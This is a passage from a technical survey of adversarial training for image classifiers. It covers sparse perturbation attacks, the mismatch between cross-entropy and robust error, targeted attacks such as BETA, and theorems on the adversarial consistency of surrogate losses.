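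Scaling down the one-step perturbations tested whether their size was the problem. If the attack had chosen good pixels and merely overshot, some intermediate size should have fooled the network, but none did so reliably. The network's accuracy was 77.5% on the original images, never fell below 69.1% at the sizes tested, and rose to 90.4% at full size. Sparse-AutoAttack, which chose very different pixels, reduced accuracy to zero. One-step training had thus taught the network to handle changes at the positions the weak attack picks, and adjusting the step size did not help.

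Zhong and colleagues also argue that the outer problem is harder for $\ell_0$ sets. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the worst perturbations for two settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the parameters. If the network's scores and their gradients vary smoothly, the gradients of the worst-case loss at the two settings differ by at most

$$L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+4L_\theta,$$

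where the constants $L$ measure that smoothness. The middle term can stay large however close the two settings are, because a tiny change in $\theta$ can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels. On CIFAR-10, two perturbations of 120 colour pixels each can be about 27 apart in straight-line distance. In an $\ell_\infty$ box with $\epsilon=8/255$, the distance is at most 3.5. The inequality only permits large jumps in the gradient and doesn't prove that they happen, but the measured curvature of the training loss was also higher than for the other sets, even with $k=1$.

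Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ keeps the single attack step and smooths the loss. It uses the TRADES loss, adds random noise to the images, and replaces the fixed labels with soft labels, which are running averages of the network's own earlier predictions. Mixing the losses on original and attacked images gave only 2.6% accuracy by itself. Adding soft labels to one-step sAT gave 29.3%, and the full combination gave 63.0%. Training took 50 minutes, compared with five and a half hours for 20-step sTRADES. With the same additions, 20-step training reached 65.5%. On ImageNet-100, the one-step method scored 72.4% after 44 hours of training, and plain 20-step sAT scored 61.2% after 325 hours. All of these accuracies were measured with Sparse-AutoAttack. Because patches lowered the 61.2% to 10.0%, differences of a few points between methods may not hold under a stronger attack.

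## Does maximising a surrogate loss find the perturbations that cause errors?

The attack in the training loop searches for the point of $U(x)$ with the highest cross-entropy, but the robust error depends only on whether $U(x)$ contains a misclassified point. With three or more classes, the model may classify the point of highest cross-entropy correctly and still misclassify another point in $U(x)$. Even an attack that maximises cross-entropy exactly can therefore miss the error.

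As Robey and colleagues argue, raising an upper bound on the error does not necessarily raise the error itself. They conclude that the adversary should maximise a lower bound on the error, so the adversary and the model need different objectives.

### A maximum without an error

To put numbers on their example, suppose there are ten classes and the adversary can reach two points. At the first point, the true class has probability 0.11, eight other classes have 0.10 each and the last has 0.09. The prediction is correct, but the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.11=2.21$. At the second point, the true class has probability 0.49 and another class has 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first point, even though it is classified correctly.

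To see why, let $M_j(x')=f_\theta(x')_j-f_\theta(x')_y$ be the lead of class $j$ over the true class $y$. The model misclassifies $x'$ when some lead is positive. Cross-entropy adds up contributions from all the leads:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{M_j(x')}\Big).$$

Each term $e^{M_j}$ is the probability of class $j$ divided by that of the true class. At the first point, all nine ratios are below 1, but they add up to 8.09. At the second point, one ratio is 1.04 and the others are zero. Many classes slightly less probable than the true class can therefore raise the loss more than one class slightly more probable than it.

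The same thing can happen with a linear classifier. Robey and colleagues take three classes with scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, an input at $(0,-1)$ whose true class is the first, and an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where it equals 0.97. The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is still correct. If the adversary moves diagonally to $(0.57,-0.43)$, the third class scores 0.57 and the true class 0.43, so the prediction is wrong, although the cross-entropy is only 0.92.

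### What a value of cross-entropy can prove

Cross-entropy is at least $\log 2\approx0.693$ at every misclassified point, so if its exact maximum over $U(x)$ is below 0.693, the model classifies every point in $U(x)$ correctly. Robey and colleagues' claim that training on a surrogate in this way "voids all guarantees" on robustness is therefore too strong. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, relies on a similar property when it requires a surrogate loss of at least 1 at a margin of zero. Cross-entropy meets this requirement after division by $\log 2$.

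A high enough maximum proves that some perturbation causes an error. With $K$ classes, the model gives the true class of a correctly classified point a probability of at least $1/K$, so the cross-entropy is at most $\log K$. For ten classes, any point with a cross-entropy above 2.30 is therefore an error. An exact maximum between 0.693 and 2.30 doesn't determine whether an error exists. Robey and colleagues remark that the surrogate can be arbitrarily large without an error, but for cross-entropy this requires the number of classes to grow. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the limit is 6.91.

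The proof of robustness needs the exact maximum of the loss or an upper bound on it. An attack may miss the maximum, so a low value found by an attack doesn't prove robustness. Dividing the expected worst-case cross-entropy by $\log 2$ gives an upper bound on the robust error, so an expected value of 0.07 guarantees a robust error of at most about 10%. An expected value above 0.693 gives no guarantee, because the bound then exceeds 100%.

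The formula for cross-entropy also shows which errors an exact maximiser can miss. The sum has $K-1$ terms, so it is at most $K-1$ times its largest term. The largest lead at the point of highest cross-entropy is therefore at most $\log(K-1)$ below the largest lead anywhere in $U(x)$. For ten classes this bound is 2.20, so if the adversary can put some rival ahead by more than 2.20, the point of highest cross-entropy is also an error. The maximiser can miss errors only when the largest possible lead is no greater than the bound. In the linear example the largest possible lead is 0.13, well below the bound of $\log 2=0.69$ for three classes.

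With two classes, $\log(K-1)$ is zero and the mismatch disappears for any network or linear model, because the loss depends only on the margin. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) assumes throughout that the loss never increases with the margin, which holds for the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. If the loss strictly decreases with the margin, as cross-entropy does, every exact maximiser has the lowest margin and so causes an error if any allowed perturbation does.

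### Maximising the largest lead

For more classes, Robey and colleagues let the adversary maximise the largest lead directly:

$$\max_{x'\in U(x)}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;M_j(x').$$

If this maximum is positive, some wrong class outscores the true one at the maximiser, so the maximiser is an error. If it is negative, the true class has the highest score everywhere in $U(x)$, so there are no errors. Every solution of this problem therefore also solves the inner problem for the zero-one loss. When the maximum is exactly zero, whether the maximiser is an error depends on the rule for ties. Robey and colleagues count a tie as correct, while *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) counts it as a successful attack.

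Attackers have used this objective, the negative of the margin, since *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Croce and Hein already noted in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) that its global maximum is positive if an adversarial example exists. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), Gao, Wang and colleagues gave a margin condition that is necessary and sufficient for robustness at an example.

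The largest lead is a good objective because it is positive at errors and negative at correctly classified points without a tie, so its maximiser is an error whenever one exists. It is not a lower bound on the zero-one loss, since a lead can be 5 and the zero-one loss is never more than 1. Being a lower bound would not be enough to make it a good objective, since the constant $-1$ is always below the zero-one loss and maximising it does not help find errors.

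Robey and colleagues say that this lets an attacker maximise the classification error directly with gradient methods. But their result describes an exact maximiser, and gradient ascent on a network may stop at a local maximum. Changing the objective removes the mismatch, but the search is still difficult because deciding whether the largest lead can be positive is the verification problem, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

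The trainer still needs a loss that gradient descent can reduce, and keeps cross-entropy. This gives a problem in two levels:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_\theta(x^*),y)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad x^*\in\arg\max_{x'\in U(x)}\;\max_{j\neq y}M_j(x').$$

Robey and colleagues call the game non-zero-sum because the trainer minimises one quantity and the adversary maximises a different one. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) points out that the problem would reduce to the ordinary min-max one if the two quantities were the same.

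With an exact adversary, the new objective bounds the robust error at least as tightly as the old one:

$$R_{01}(\theta)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_\theta(x^*),y)}{\log 2}\;\le\;\frac{R_\ell(\theta)}{\log 2}.$$

The first inequality holds because $x^*$ is an error whenever $U(x)$ contains one, and the second holds because $x^*$ is in $U(x)$. In the ten-class example, the zero-one loss is 1, the new bound is 1.03 and the old bound is 3.18. Both objectives are therefore upper bounds on the robust error, but neither inequality implies that minimising the bound also minimises the robust error.

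### One search per class

Even with the right objective, gradient ascent can target the wrong class. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, give an example with three classes, whose scores are $2x_1$, $x_1$ and $10x_2$. At $x=(1,0)$ the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The adversary can move the input by at most 0.3. The second class has the next-highest score, so ascent on the largest lead over the true class reduces $x_1$ to 0.7. The second class is still behind by 0.7 there, and it cannot overtake the first while $x_1$ is positive. Moving to $(1,\,0.3)$ instead raises the third class's score to 3, above the first class's 2, and causes an error.

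A separate search for each wrong class avoids this problem. The order of the two maximisations doesn't matter, so the adversary can maximise each lead $M_j$ over $U(x)$ and then keep the result with the largest lead. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) call this a multi-targeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. They prove that it finds the optimal perturbation in $K-1$ runs if the model is linear on $U(x)$ and $U(x)$ is convex. Each lead is then linear, so any local maximum is also global. The largest lead is a maximum of several linear functions, so ascent on it may follow one that doesn't reach the highest value.

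In a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input coordinate, ordinary PGD with two random starts found an error for 96.2% of the inputs that had one. The rate was 92.4% when only one wrong class could outscore the correct one. The multi-targeted attack found an error in every case.

On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the MultiTargeted attack lowered accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for a carefully tuned PGD that used the same number of gradients. On their MNIST network, tuned PGD was slightly stronger, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is far from linear near the data, so extra random starts help more there than extra target classes.

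Gao and colleagues separated the effect of the objective from the effect of searching class by class. For each dataset, they attacked an adversarially trained network with 20 steps of PGD and measured the percentage of test images on which the attack succeeded.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.3 | 73.6 | 41.9 |
| Largest lead | 49.1 | 74.6 | 45.1 |
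| Each lead in a separate search | 51.4 | 76.5 | 47.6 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy gained less than one point, while searching class by class gained more than two. The class-by-class search also used more computation, which may explain part of its gain.

### The BETA algorithm

Robey and colleagues base their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), on the same principle. For an input $x$ with label $y$, it works as follows.

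1. Start one perturbed copy of $x$ for every wrong class $j$.
2. Move each copy a step in the direction that increases its own lead $M_j$, using a standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop.
3. Project each copy back into $U(x)$ and into the valid range of pixel values.
4. After a fixed number of steps, compare the final leads and return the copy with the largest one.

In adversarial training, the trainer computes the cross-entropy at the returned copy and takes one descent step in $\theta$. A smoothed variant trains on all the copies and gives more weight to those with larger leads. With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches per example, so ten steps of BETA need about as many gradients as 90 steps of PGD.

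They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$ and tested each against FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA and Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The comparison includes TRADES and MART, which puts extra weight on misclassified examples. Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the table lists the lowest accuracy across the five attacks. The "best" checkpoint is the one selected by early stopping on held-out data, and the "last" is the network at the end of training.

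| Training attack or method | Best: original images | Best: lowest under attack | Last: original images | Last: lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 43.6 | 83.2 | 39.5 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.3 | 81.4 | 41.0 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8 | 44.8 | 77.2 | 41.1 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0 | 41.4 | 86.7 | 41.0 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.3 | 85.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 45.3 | 81.7 | 45.3 |

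At the best checkpoint, ten steps of BETA give 0.7 points more than ten steps of PGD and slightly less than MART. At the last checkpoint, the same BETA network is 3.0 to 4.6 points ahead of the other methods. BETA's advantage therefore comes mostly from avoiding robust overfitting, and early stopping removes most of that advantage.

The experiment doesn't show that the new objective is responsible. BETA training both changed the objective and made the search much longer, and the table contains no network trained on cross-entropy with nine searches per example. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that BETA takes far more computation than PGD or TRADES.

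The strongest attack in the comparison is Auto-PGD for some networks and BETA for others. For the last PGD-trained checkpoint, it is 40 steps of plain PGD, which left 39.5% accuracy, while Auto-PGD left 42.6%. So a nominally stronger attack can miss errors that a simpler one finds.

### BETA and AutoAttack

BETA's estimates of robustness are very close to AutoAttack's. AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and Square Attack, a random search. Robey and colleagues ran BETA for 30 steps with one start on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks. The networks' accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, and BETA took about a fifth of the time.

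They also ran 30 steps of targeted Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's components. It matched BETA on one network and was slightly stronger on the other eight. Like BETA, it runs a separate search for each wrong class, and it maximises a rescaled lead. The result is therefore good evidence for targeted searches, but it gives no reason to prefer BETA to AutoAttack's targeted attack.

### When the gradient vanishes

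Cross-entropy can fail an attacker for a second reason, which has nothing to do with where its maximum lies. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x\ell=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x f_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x f_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. If the model is almost certain of the true class, then $p_y$ is close to 1, every coefficient is close to zero, and rounding can make the computed gradient exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow.

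Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD on cross-entropy was ineffective because almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant makes the probabilities less extreme without changing any predicted label, and this was enough for PGD to give a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

Scaling up the scores, by contrast, reduces the mismatch. Multiplying them all by 10 multiplies every lead by 10, while the limit of $\log(K-1)$ stays the same. In the linear example with three classes, the best lead grows from 0.13 to 1.3, and the perturbation that exactly maximises cross-entropy now causes an error. Large scores therefore make the maximum of cross-entropy more useful, although they make its gradient less useful.

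The largest lead doesn't lose its gradient when the model is confident, but extreme scaling can still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. This ratio, the DLR loss, doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant. Over 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, the best standard version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the largest lead and 50.5% with DLR. These averages combine both failures of cross-entropy, so they don't measure how often its exact maximum is in the wrong place.

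Later tests suggest that the ease of the search matters at least as much as the mismatch. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared losses on 29 of the most robust published networks, but did not test BETA. On most of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, PGD on the largest lead lowered accuracy about two points further than PGD on cross-entropy. On ImageNet, where 1,000 classes leave the most room for a mismatch, it did no better than cross-entropy on three of eleven networks.

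Xie and colleagues also tried maximising the difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the true-class probability. This difference has the same sign as the largest lead, so maximising either one exactly would find errors on the same images. With PGD, however, the difference in probabilities reduced accuracy more than the other losses did on every network. On ImageNet, it left accuracy 0.6 to 1.6 points lower than the best of the other losses.

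*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that maximising the largest lead of any wrong class over the correct one was the most reliable choice on average, but worse than maximising cross-entropy on some networks. Switching from one loss to another during a run always gave a stronger attack than using either loss alone.

### The reflected loss

Mianjy and Arora propose another lower bound for the adversary. With two classes and margin $m$, they replace cross-entropy $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ by its reflection about the origin:

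$$\ell_-(m)=-\ell(-m)=-\log(1+e^{m}).$$

Both functions decrease as the margin grows, so an exact adversary reaches the same points with either. But an approximate attack takes a different path with each. At a margin of 10, cross-entropy has a slope of about $-0.00005$, while the reflected loss has a slope of almost $-1$. The reflected loss is also concave in the margin, which allows Mianjy and Arora to prove a convergence guarantee for PGD.

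They consider a network with one hidden layer of $n_h$ leaky ReLUs, which output $\max(\alpha z,z)$, and an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$. The output weights are fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt{n_h}$, and $W$ is the matrix of hidden weights. The guarantee requires a permitted input with a margin of at most $-\beta\|W\|$, where $\beta\ge2\epsilon(1-\alpha)$. Let $q^*$ be the probability of the wrong class at that input, and $q$ its probability at the best point that PGD visits. For a step size $\eta\le1/\|W\|^2$, after $T$ steps,

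$$q^*\;\le\;2q+\frac{4\epsilon^2}{\eta T}.$$

The last term goes to zero as $T$ grows, so PGD eventually reaches about half the wrong-class probability of the strong attack. That alone does not guarantee an error, which requires a wrong-class probability of at least one half. A stronger inequality in the proof guarantees an error after enough steps if $q^*$ exceeds about 0.85. The guarantee excludes attacks that only just change the label, because an iterative method may need an unlimited number of steps to find them.

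To analyse the whole training procedure, Mianjy and Arora assume bounded inputs that a linear classifier can separate with a margin $\gamma>\epsilon$. Training then brings the expected share of examples with an attack that meets the $\beta$ condition below any chosen level. The number of steps needed grows like $1/(\gamma-\epsilon)^2$. The result holds for any width and any bounded starting weights, but only for data that a linear classifier could already separate. If $\alpha=1$, the network is linear, $\beta$ can be zero, and the guarantee covers the ordinary robust error.

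On a classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s trained without an adversary, $\ell_2$ PGD caused an error rate of 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. FGSM caused an error rate of 23.6% with either loss. With two classes, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction and differ only in length, and FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components. The reflected loss therefore helps an attack whose steps shrink with the gradient, and normalising the steps can give much of the same benefit.

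Training with the reflected loss also helped on this task. Under the reflected $\ell_2$ attack, a network trained on that attack had an error of 0.8%, compared with 3.4% for one trained on the cross-entropy version.

For CIFAR-10, Mianjy and Arora aimed the reflected loss at the most likely wrong class, although their three-class example shows that this choice can fail. With 16 attack steps and $\epsilon=8/255$, the resulting network's robust accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 48.9% after ordinary PGD training.

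## Does minimising the worst-case surrogate loss minimise robust error?

Even with an exact adversary, the worst-case cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the robust error, so minimising it perfectly could still produce a poor classifier. To isolate this problem, suppose that the inner maximisation is always exact, the trainer knows the data distribution, and the score can be any function of the input. With two classes, the attacker's choice of surrogate loss then makes no difference.

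### Consistency without an adversary

Let $f(x)$ be the score, $y=\pm1$ the label and $\phi(yf(x))$ the surrogate loss. If an input is positive with probability $\eta$, giving it a score of $a$ has the expected loss

$$C_\phi(\eta,a)=\eta\,\phi(a)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-a).$$

Without an adversary, the trainer can choose the score at each input separately. For the logistic loss $\phi(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ and $\eta=0.8$, the best score is $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$, which is positive and so predicts the more likely label. At $\eta=1/2$ the best score is 0, and either label is wrong half the time.

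A loss is consistent if, for every distribution, any sequence of functions whose expected losses approach the minimum also has errors that approach the minimum. Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2006 that every convex loss with a negative slope at zero is consistent, and Frank and Niles-Weed build on this theorem. Such losses include the logistic loss, the exponential loss and the hinge loss $\max(1-m,0)$.

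### A minimal loss with a robust error of 1

Frank and Niles-Weed call a loss adversarially consistent if, for every distribution, every sequence of functions that drives the robust surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum. They show that the logistic loss is not adversarially consistent, using an example adapted from *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022).

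Let positive and negative examples be equally likely and follow the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius $R$. Let $\epsilon=2R$, so that the adversary can move any example to any point of the ball. Now take the functions

$$f_n(x)=\begin{cases}1/n & \text{at the centre of the ball},\\ -1/n & \text{everywhere else}.\end{cases}$$

The adversary moves positive examples away from the centre and negative examples to the centre. The margin is $-1/n$ in both cases, so

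$$R_\phi(f_n)=\log\big(1+e^{1/n}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{01}(f_n)=1.$$

The robust surrogate risk is 0.744 at $n=10$ and 0.698 at $n=100$, and approaches $\log2=0.693$. No function has a lower risk, because the input carries no information about the label, so the expected logistic loss is at least $\log2$ even without an adversary. The surrogate risk therefore converges to its minimum along the sequence while the robust error stays at 1, even though a constant classifier has a robust error of one half. The upper bound on the robust error still holds, but its lowest possible value here is 1, so minimising it cannot guarantee a robust error below 1.

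The limit of the sequence, $f=0$, is harmless because, if a score of zero counts as negative, it gives every input the same label and has a robust error of one half. In ordinary classification, a loss is consistent if every minimiser of the expected loss also minimises the error, so it is enough to check the minimisers. Under an adversary that check is not enough, because a tiny score of the wrong sign anywhere in $U(x)$ causes an error.

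The same failure can occur without a jump at the centre. One case is the earlier example of two normal classes with means $+1$ and $-1$, now with $\epsilon=1.5$ and the linear scores $f_n(x)=x/n$. The robust surrogate risk falls from 0.720 at $n=10$ to 0.696 at $n=100$, and again approaches its minimum of $\log 2$ as $n$ grows. The robust error stays at 0.691, compared with one half for a constant classifier.

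The perturbation set need not be a ball either. Suppose all the data lie at one input $x$, half with each label, and $U(x)$ contains a second point $z$. Scores of $1/n$ at $x$ and $-1/n$ at $z$ then give the same losses and errors as in the ball. Even an $\ell_0$ neighbourhood with $k=1$ contains such a point.

### Which losses are adversarially consistent?

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a simple condition decides the matter. They assume that the loss is continuous and non-negative, never increases with the margin, and tends to zero as the margin grows. Such a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when

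$$\inf_a\;\frac{\phi(a)+\phi(-a)}{2}\;<\;\phi(0).$$

The left-hand side is the lowest expected loss on an input whose label is equally likely to be positive or negative. The condition therefore requires that a score of zero does not minimise this loss. No convex loss meets this condition, because convexity makes the average of $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(-a)$ at least $\phi(0)$.

Two losses that do meet it are the $\rho$-margin loss, $\min(1,\max(1-m/\rho,0))$, and the shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m-\tau})$ with $\tau>0$. The table gives the average of $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(-a)$ for $\rho=1$ and $\tau=1$.

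| Loss | $a=0$ | $a=0.1$ | $a=1$ | $a=5$ | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.813 | 2.507 | no |
| Sigmoid, no shift | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | no |
| $\rho$-margin | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.500 | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.508 | yes |

The ordinary sigmoid isn't convex, but it still fails because a score of zero is as good as any other. With the $\rho$-margin loss, the functions $f_n$ from the ball example have a worst-case loss of 1 for every $n$. A constant score of $\rho$ has an expected loss of one half, so the loss of $f_n$ no longer approaches the minimum.

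Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the condition is sufficient by starting from an optimal attack, which exists by the minimax theorem for surrogate losses. If $R_\phi(f_n)$ approaches its minimum, then $f_n$ must come close to minimising the ordinary expected loss on the attacked data, and no other attack can raise the loss of $f_n$ much further. Under the condition, there is some $c>0$ such that any score between $-c$ and $c$ has an expected loss well above the minimum, whatever $\eta$ is. Almost all attacked inputs must therefore have scores outside this range.

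Suppose the attack leaves a positive example with a score above $c$, but some other point of $U(x)$ has a score of zero or less. Moving the example there would raise its loss by at least $\phi(0)-\phi(c)$. If this were possible for more than a vanishing share of examples, the attack would not be close to the best one. So the robust error approaches the error on the attacked data, which approaches its minimum.

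The theorem covers two classes and norm-ball perturbations, and the proof extends to other perturbation sets given suitable existence and minimax theorems. The $\rho$-margin loss is consistent, but it is flat at negative margins, so an example that the model clearly gets wrong under attack contributes no gradient. Gradient descent may therefore fail to reach the minimum that the theorem is about.

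### The dispute over calibration

Much of the early work studied calibration, which is easier to check than consistency. A loss is calibrated if it is consistent for every distribution that puts all the data at a single input, with any mixture of the two labels. Calibration is necessary for consistency. In ordinary classification with unrestricted scores it is also sufficient, because the trainer can choose the score at each input separately, but this argument fails when an adversary can perturb the inputs.

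Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, considered linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1. An $\ell_2$ adversary can then cause an error exactly when the original margin is at most $\epsilon$. They proved that no convex loss is calibrated for this class and described a family of non-convex losses that are. They also stated that calibration implies consistency.

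Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) refuted that last statement in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* by proving that no continuous function of the margin is consistent for these linear classifiers on every distribution. This includes worst-case losses, because the worst-case version of $\phi(m)$ is $\phi(m-\epsilon)$ when $\phi$ never increases.

In one of their examples, inputs are spread uniformly around the unit circle, with $\epsilon=0.71$. Labels are positive between $-90$ and 90 degrees and negative between 180 and 270 degrees. Between 90 and 180 degrees, they are negative with probability $3/4$. The best weight vector points at 45 degrees and has a robust error of 50.0%. Minimising four different surrogate losses on ten million examples gave directions of 7 to 8 degrees and robust errors of about 52.6%, even though two of the four losses are calibrated.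 At 45 degrees, the classifier fails under attack on every input in the noisy quadrant, so fitting those inputs a little better reduces the surrogate losses but not the robust error. Minimising the losses therefore pulls the weight vector away from the optimum, and more data would not correct this.

Meunier and colleagues objected to how both groups handled ties. If a score of zero counts as an error for both labels, no convex loss is consistent even without an adversary, because a score of zero minimises every convex loss when both labels are equally likely at a single input. Its error would then be 1, while the lowest possible error is one half. They gave ties a fixed label and found that convex losses still fail under an adversary. For unrestricted scores, they showed that calibration essentially requires zero not to minimise $\phi(a)+\phi(-a)$. They conjectured that losses such as the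 shifted sigmoid are also consistent, but could not prove it.

In a corrigendum, Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim about consistency and corrected their definition of calibration, but their negative result for convex losses still holds. Frank and Niles-Weed then proved the conjecture for the case where the score can be any function. In that case, the condition for consistency is the same as the condition for calibration, so calibrated losses are consistent after all.

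The counterexample for linear classifiers still stands, but the adversary only partly explains it. Even in ordinary classification, calibration may not imply consistency when the class of functions is limited. Awasthi and colleagues prove that calibrated losses are consistent under two extra conditions: some function in the class has zero robust error, and the class contains a minimiser of the surrogate loss over all functions. To show why the second condition is needed, they use two line segments that a linear classifier can separate robustly. Training with a calibrated ramp loss gave a robust error of 7.8%, because no weight vector of length 1 brings that loss to zero. The error fell to 0% with a $\rho$-margin loss that can reach zero within the class.

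*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) replaces such all-or-nothing statements with inequalities for a given class of functions, and also proves them for smooth adversarial losses related to cross-entropy. The inequalities contain an extra term, the minimisability gap, which measures the gain from letting the trainer choose a different function from the class for each input.

### Distributions on which convex losses work

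A convex loss fails on some distributions but can work on others. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* shows that, if the data have a density, it works exactly when there is essentially only one adversarial Bayes classifier.

Suppose that $A_1$ and $A_2$ both reach the lowest robust error. They count as "equivalent up to degeneracy" when no relabelling of the points on which they disagree raises that error. Formally, every set $A$ with

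$$A_1\cap A_2\;\subseteq\;A\;\subseteq\;A_1\cup A_2$$

must also be an adversarial Bayes classifier. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if every two of them are equivalent in this sense. A convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is adversarially consistent for a distribution exactly when this uniqueness holds.

In the ball example, labelling everything positive and labelling everything negative are both optimal. A classifier that labels half of the ball positive lies between these two but has a robust error of 1, so uniqueness fails. For the normal classes with means $+1$ and $-1$, uniqueness holds exactly when $\epsilon<1$. The logistic loss is therefore consistent on this distribution until $\epsilon$ is large enough to make a constant classifier optimal. If the two normal classes have the same mean but different variances, uniqueness holds for every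 $\epsilon$.

A small $\epsilon$ does not always guarantee uniqueness, since the same paper cites a distribution with a unique ordinary Bayes classifier but no unique adversarial Bayes classifier at any $\epsilon>0$. There is also no general method for finding all the adversarial Bayes classifiers in more than one dimension, so it is unclear whether the condition holds for image data.

Convex losses are also safe when some classifier has a robust error of zero, with or without a density. The minimum of the robust surrogate risk is then zero as well, and

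$$R_{01}(f)\;\le\;\frac{R_\phi(f)}{\phi(0)}.$$

For the logistic loss, this is the usual bound with $\phi(0)=\log2$. In the ball example, the bound was useless because its right-hand side could not fall below 1. Here the right-hand side can reach zero, and the robust error must then be zero too.

### How quickly does the robust error fall?

Consistency describes what happens as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, but training always stops somewhat above that minimum. A surrogate risk bound bounds the excess robust error in terms of the excess surrogate risk, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. For the $\rho$-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the excess robust error is at most the excess surrogate risk. The loss is never below the zero-one loss, so the surrogate risk is never below the robust error. The two have the same minimum, and subtracting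 it from both gives the bound.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, extends this to other losses. Let $\eta^*$ be the probability of the positive class at an input after an optimal attack, and suppose that $\eta^*$ almost always differs from one half by at least $\alpha$. Write $C_\phi^*(\eta)$ for the lowest value of $C_\phi(\eta,a)$ over all scores $a$, and $R_{01}^*$ and $R_\phi^*$ for the lowest possible risks. If $C_\phi^*(\tfrac12-\alpha)<\phi(0)$, then

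$$R_{01}(f)-R_{01}^*\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C_\phi^*(\tfrac12-\alpha)}\;\big(R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*\big).$$

An adversarially consistent loss allows $\alpha=0$, so its bound holds for every distribution. For the logistic loss, the bound multiplies the excess surrogate risk by about 20 at $\alpha=0.25$ and about 520 at $\alpha=0.05$. An excess surrogate risk of 0.001 therefore guarantees an excess robust error of at most 2% when $\alpha=0.25$, but at most 52% when $\alpha=0.05$. The condition concerns the data after the attack, so clear-cut labels on the original data are not enough.

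Normally distributed classes do not satisfy the condition for any positive $\alpha$, because some attacked inputs lie arbitrarily close to the point where both labels are equally likely. In the example with means $+1$ and $-1$, the share of attacked inputs with $\eta^*$ between 0.45 and 0.55 is 14% at $\epsilon=0.5$ and 68% at $\epsilon=0.9$.

Frank also proves a bound for convex losses that holds when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The bound depends on the distribution of $\eta^*$ and weakens as more attacked inputs have nearly equal label probabilities. Its constants are large. For the normal classes at $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound on the excess robust error falls below 1 only when the excess logistic loss is below about $2\times10^{-7}$. Frank attributes some of the constants to the method of proof and leaves open how far the bounds can be improved.

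### TRADES

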